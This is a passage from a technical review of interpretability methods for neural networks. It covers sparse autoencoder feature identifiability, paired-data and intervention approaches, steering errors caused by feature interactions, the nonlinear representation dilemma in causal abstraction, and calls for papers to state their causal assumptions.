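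In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and asked another language model to describe the atoms. In many cases, especially for larger models, the descriptions predicted the atoms' activity about as well as they did for trained models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions did no better than chance.

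The atoms from random networks aren't necessarily wrong, because a random network still passes on information about which token it received. These atoms tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, whereas atoms from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An atom that responds only to the word "Starbucks" could score highly in either kind of network, so a good description doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

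### Agreement on the wrong features

Two training runs can produce matching atoms for reasons unrelated to the network. If both use the same frozen random decoder, their atoms match perfectly even though none were learned. A shared random seed can cause a milder version of this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, that all its SAEs started from the same seed. Matching atoms in SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore partly reflect their common starting point.

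Dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree on the same wrong atoms because they share a training objective. In the worked example with two on-off features, a TopK SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct every activation exactly only if its three atoms point along a, b and a + b + c. Every training run that reaches exact reconstruction therefore learns the merged atom a + b + c, even when c = 0 and the features simply add. Training also favours the wrong atoms for the nested features of Chanin and colleagues, where full absorption has the lowest L1 penalty. Better optimisation would make the runs agree more closely on the absorbed atoms.

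Song and colleagues propose using agreement between training runs as a proxy for accuracy, because the two rose together in their synthetic tests. But those tests only covered features that add, so we can't tell from them whether agreement still tracks accuracy when features multiply or when one never appears without another. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that finding the same feature in several training runs doesn't confirm its meaning.

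Changing the settings as well as the seed gives a stronger test. If a "Starbucks" atom appears in a large dictionary but a smaller one, or one with a different k, has only "star" and "coffee", then the merging depends on the researcher's choices. An atom that appears under every setting tried is less likely to be a product of one of them. It could still be a merged atom, because every SAE is trained to use few active atoms, whatever its k or dictionary size.

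## Interventions and paired data as a way to choose between descriptions

A list of activations doesn't show which of them differ by a single feature. In the worked example with two on-off features, passive data contain only the points 0, a, b and a + b + c and how often each occurs. If researchers can also switch z₁ by itself, they learn that this pairs 0 with a, and b with a + b + c. In the XOR description, whose features are z₁ and z₁ XOR z₂, both features change within each pair.

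In the example of statements about cities, inserting "not" into "Paris is in France" changes whether the sentence is negated and whether it is true, but the city and country still match. Replacing France with Australia changes whether the sentence is true and whether the city and country match, but not whether it is negated. Each edit changes exactly one of "negated" and "match", whereas inserting "not" changes both "negated" and "true". Treating these two edits as the elementary changes therefore gives a reason to prefer "negated" and "match", which independence and sparsity could not supply. But this reason depends on the choice of edits. Inserting "not" and changing the country together can negate a sentence while keeping it true, and someone who treated that as a single elementary change could defend "negated" and "true" in the same way.

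### Holding one feature fixed

If g is a polynomial that meets the rank condition, passive data determine the features up to an affine map. Ahuja and colleagues prove that one extra data set can then separate one feature, zᵢ, from the rest. In this data set, zᵢ is constant while the other features still fill an open region of r − 1 dimensions. Researchers have to know that some feature is constant, but not which one or at what value. If they require one learned feature, z′ₖ, to be constant on the same data, then z′ₖ equals zᵢ up to a shift and a scale.

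The proof is by contradiction. Affine recovery already gives

z′ₖ = e zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} αⱼzⱼ + m.

On the extra data set, z′ₖ and zᵢ are both constant, so the sum over the other features must be constant too. If some αⱼ were not zero, those features could move slightly in the direction of α and change the sum. So every αⱼ is zero, and e must be nonzero because the affine map is invertible.

This rules out the false pair u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₁ − z₂, which fits the running example when the decoder allows squares. When z₁ is held at 1, these become 1 + z₂ and 1 − z₂, and neither is constant as z₂ varies.

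In the simulations with 200 coordinates, one such data set per feature raised the mean correlation with the true features to between 95% and 100%, even for the causally related features on which the search for independent supports had done poorly.

Ahuja and colleagues also allow the extra data to be a subset of existing data, such as all images with the same background colour, so no experiment is needed. The text equivalent would be a collection written entirely in French. However, thousands of other features may be zero throughout any modest collection of French texts. The values of the features other than French then don't fill an open region, so the theorem can't be used to identify which of the constant directions stands for French.

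For maps that are not polynomials, fixing a feature at one value is not enough to recover it. The false feature z₁ + (z₁ − 1)z₂ is constant when z₁ = 1 but depends on z₂ at every other value of z₁. A second data set with z₁ = 0 rules it out, because there it varies with z₂. Ahuja and colleagues prove that enough fixed values per feature allow approximate recovery up to an invertible function. On images of two balls, the mean correlation was 33% to 43% with one value per feature, 77% to 88% with five, and hardly higher with nine.

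### Pairs that differ in a few unknown concepts

Two texts that differ in some respects are easier to find than a collection that holds exactly one feature fixed. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from such pairs without labels for which concepts changed. In the paper's example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three concepts but not the shape or the object. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes Δx, the difference between the two texts' activations, as a sparse code and reconstructs Δx from that code with a linear decoder.

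The theory makes four assumptions:

- the activation is a linear function of the concepts;
- the atoms of all concepts that change within pairs are linearly independent;
- the changes, taken together, span every direction of concept space that varies;
- for each concept, every other varying concept changes in some pair where the first one doesn't, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Concepts that stay the same cancel out of Δx, so the total number of features can exceed d as long as no more than d of them ever change within a pair. The two members of a pair don't have to be similar, since the last assumption can hold even if each pair differs in all but one of the varying concepts.

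Under these assumptions, the SSAE recovers the atoms of the varying concepts up to order and scale. Exact reconstruction alone determines the concept changes only up to an invertible linear mixture. Any mixture that does more than reorder and rescale the changes raises the average number of non-zero entries, so a limit set at the true average excludes it. The guarantee also requires the code to have exactly one entry per varying concept. Joshi and colleagues used an L1 constraint and a much longer code, so the guarantee covers an idealised version of what they trained.

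They measured the mean correlation between concept labels and the best-matching code entries, using final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B.

| Data | SSAE | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changed per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
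| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE has a large advantage only for the correlated concepts, which usually occur together in ordinary text but are separated in each pair. On the biographies, its lead was far smaller than the standard deviation of its score, which was 0.21. Mueller and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found that the SSAE's correlations remained stable even when two labels always occurred together in the training sentences. On Gemma, though, it did not beat SAEs trained on ordinary text.

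Joshi and colleagues also tested steering. An English-to-French vector that the SSAE learned from words for occupations worked on words for household objects too, while the SAEs' vectors did no better than simple baselines. Making the code longer than the number of varying concepts substantially lowered the correlations but improved steering. This result fits the theory less well and suggests that good steering doesn't require one entry per concept.

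### When the concepts interact

An interaction violates the first assumption. If z₁ changes by Δz₁ while z₂ stays the same, the running example gives

Δx = (a + c z₂) Δz₁.

The direction now depends on z₂, so no single atom fits every pair. An SSAE with one atom per concept would learn roughly a plus c times the average of z₂.

We can rescue the guarantee by counting the product z₁z₂ as a third concept with its own atom c.

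| Change in the text | Entries that change |
|---|---|
| z₁, while z₂ is off | z₁ |
| z₁, while z₂ is on | z₁ and z₁z₂ |
| z₂, while z₁ is off | z₂ |
| z₂, while z₁ is on | z₂ and z₁z₂ |

Each of the three entries stays the same in some pair where the other two both change. If the strengths are graded and a, b and c are linearly independent, the theorem therefore identifies all three directions. Sparse coding of single activations left c ambiguous. Pairs resolve this because the product can change while one parent stays the same. Suppose a dictionary uses c + λa in place of c. Its entry for a is then z₁ − λz₁z₂, which changes even when only z₂ does, so those pairs would need three non-zero entries instead of two.

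On-off features are still a problem because their changes don't vary continuously. If both features switch on in the same pair, the merged dictionary can represent the difference with one entry, for the atom a + b + c, while the unmerged dictionary needs three, for a, b and c. The two dictionaries need the same number of entries for the changes in the table, so sparsity again favours merging overall.

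The partner feature z₂ also has to change within pairs. If it differs only between pairs, the product changes only when z₁ does, and c is ambiguous up to multiples of a. Interactions also weaken the cancellation. If ten features change within pairs and each interacts with 100 features that don't, Δx can contain 1,000 product atoms, which can't all be linearly independent in 768 dimensions.

### Steering misses the product

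Even a perfectly recovered atom a is the right steering vector for z₁ only where z₂ is zero. Elsewhere it is off by c z₂ for each unit added to z₁. Suppose, for example, that a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and we want to raise z₁ by one.

| z₂ | Correct movement, a + c z₂ | Length of the error from adding a | Cosine between a and the correct movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 |
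| 1 | (0.4, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0, 1.6) | 2 | −0.12 |

At z₂ = 2, the atom points in slightly the wrong direction. Researchers often steer instead with the average difference between activations with and without a concept. If the three values of z₂ are equally common, that average is (0.4, 0, 0.8), which is exact at z₂ = 1 and off by a distance of 1 at the other two values. PolySAE's steering test similarly left out the product of two atoms when it added them.

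The table also suggests a test. Let z₁ be whether a review is in the past tense and z₂ how positive it is. Researchers would write pairs of reviews that differ only in tense, at three levels of positivity, and average the activation differences at each level to get D(0), D(1) and D(2). If tense and positivity add, the three averages are equal. If they multiply, the average changes by c from each level to the next. Unequal changes would mean an interaction of some other form, which researchers could not detect with only two levels.

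Noise makes the averages differ even without an interaction, and because lengths are never negative, the length of a step can be above zero from noise alone. It is safer to estimate the direction of c from half of the pairs and measure the step along it in the other half. If single differences vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 5, then with 400 measured pairs per level the standard error of a step is about 0.35, small enough to detect a c of length 1. The levels also need a meaningful scale, since stretching the gap between two of them would bend a straight line.

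Published steering results show that the best vector depends on context. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variance in steering directions to concepts taking different forms in different contexts. Reweighting the prompts to get a better average didn't help, since it left the vector almost unchanged. Interactions would produce this pattern, but so would any other dependence on context.

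A steering failure may also arise after the edited layer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes steering Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions with a fixed vector built to favour correct answers. The vector instead favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, whether correct or wrong. This result does not require two features to multiply in the activation. Comparing D at several levels avoids the problem because it uses only the activations, not the output.

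### Editing the text and editing the activation

Only changes to the text can show how features combine in g. Edits to the activation are additive by construction, so they show only how later layers respond.

The edit can also produce an activation that the network never would. With on-off features, adding a to b gives a + b, but the network produces a + b + c when both features are on. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit often move activations outside their natural distribution, and it mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. This can be harmless, but it is misleading if later layers respond in a way they wouldn't to any natural activation.

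Large replacements carry an extra risk. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that effects measured by swapping in another input's activation include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the two activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along a curved surface fitted to real activations, to stay within their natural range. If that surface captured the interaction, the method would follow a + c z₂, whereas ordinary steering follows a.

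### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, they apply an invertible alignment map to the activation and assign some of the resulting coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. They then replace one variable's coordinates with those from another input, undo the map and run the rest of the network. The score is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding replacement.

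Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. This test then cannot distinguish between those algorithms. The conditions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, different inputs give different activations in every layer, every layer can produce every output, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in order. Since each input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can in effect look up the input and send each replacement to an activation that yields the required answer.

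The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Pythia models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. A nonlinear map aligned this algorithm perfectly even with randomly initialised models. With linear maps, the alignment score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The nonlinear map scored poorly when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, apparently because it had learned the training names.

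The theorem no longer applies if the map must be linear, but features that interact then fail the test. In the on-off example, a linear replacement can correctly turn 0 into a when z₁ comes on. If it otherwise leaves b unchanged, it turns b into a + b instead of a + b + c. A nonlinear map could add the missing c, but a sufficiently flexible one could add anything else as well. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and case-by-case judgement elsewhere.

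Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and still defend the framework. They compare the theorem to older arguments by Putnam and Searle that, on a loose enough definition, a physical system implements any computation. In their view, a perfect alignment gives control over the network and so counts as implementation in a minimal sense, but a good explanation must also predict what the network does with new inputs. For example, if a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation, the explanation that the child compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the results predicts success with pairs of arrows too, while a map tailored to the original shapes predicts nothing about arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's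 behaviour on altered versions of a task.

The reply is persuasive within limits, and it gives a usable criterion for choosing between dictionaries. In the on-off case with c = −2b, suppose the data contain every state except "both on". An additive description in z₁ and z₂ and one in z₁ and z₁ XOR z₂ both fit the observed states exactly. For the missing state, the first predicts a + b and the second predicts a − b, which is correct. Once all four states are known, adding a product term makes the two descriptions agree everywhere, so prediction at that layer can no longer distinguish them.

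*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can match exactly under corresponding interventions even if nothing specifies which part of the network represents which variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist for the same pair, and it limits representations to linear maps of bounded size.

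### Proposals to state the assumptions

Two position papers argue that researchers should say what makes their conclusions unique. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to name the exact quantity they estimate, the interventions that define it, and the set of alternatives that the evidence can't tell apart. They sort claims by Judea Pearl's three levels, which concern, from lowest to highest, correlation, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened to the same input under a different intervention.

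In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of 185 scored claims used language from a higher level than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper reports that an activation-swapping experiment found "the circuit". The figure depends on how one reads ordinary words such as "encodes", which the study places at the highest level although many researchers mean only that a probe can read the feature. Excluding claims that rest on such conventional wording lowers the share to 47%. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. *Causality is Key* itself warns against treating the figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

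Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section listing the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five of the ten treated a validation score, such as how completely a circuit reproduces a behaviour, as if it established the cause. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so the result is weak evidence about the main texts. Depending on the coding rule, 19 to 26 of those 30 papers substituted a score for an argument.

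Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. say in the abstract whether a claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each core assumption;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

They expect the objection that interpretability is engineering and needs no causal theory, and reply that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. They also concede that such sections could become boilerplate, which reviewers would have to check for.

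Their list of typical assumptions for SAEs includes that the dictionary is the network's true basis, that its features don't split further, that each feature stands for one concept, and that no relevant feature is missing. It doesn't include additivity. A paper that steers with an SAE atom could add a sentence saying it assumes that the feature has the same effect on the activation whatever else is active. A difference between D(0) and D(2) larger than noise explains would refute this assumption. If the assumption is wrong, each unit of steering would produce an error of c z₂.
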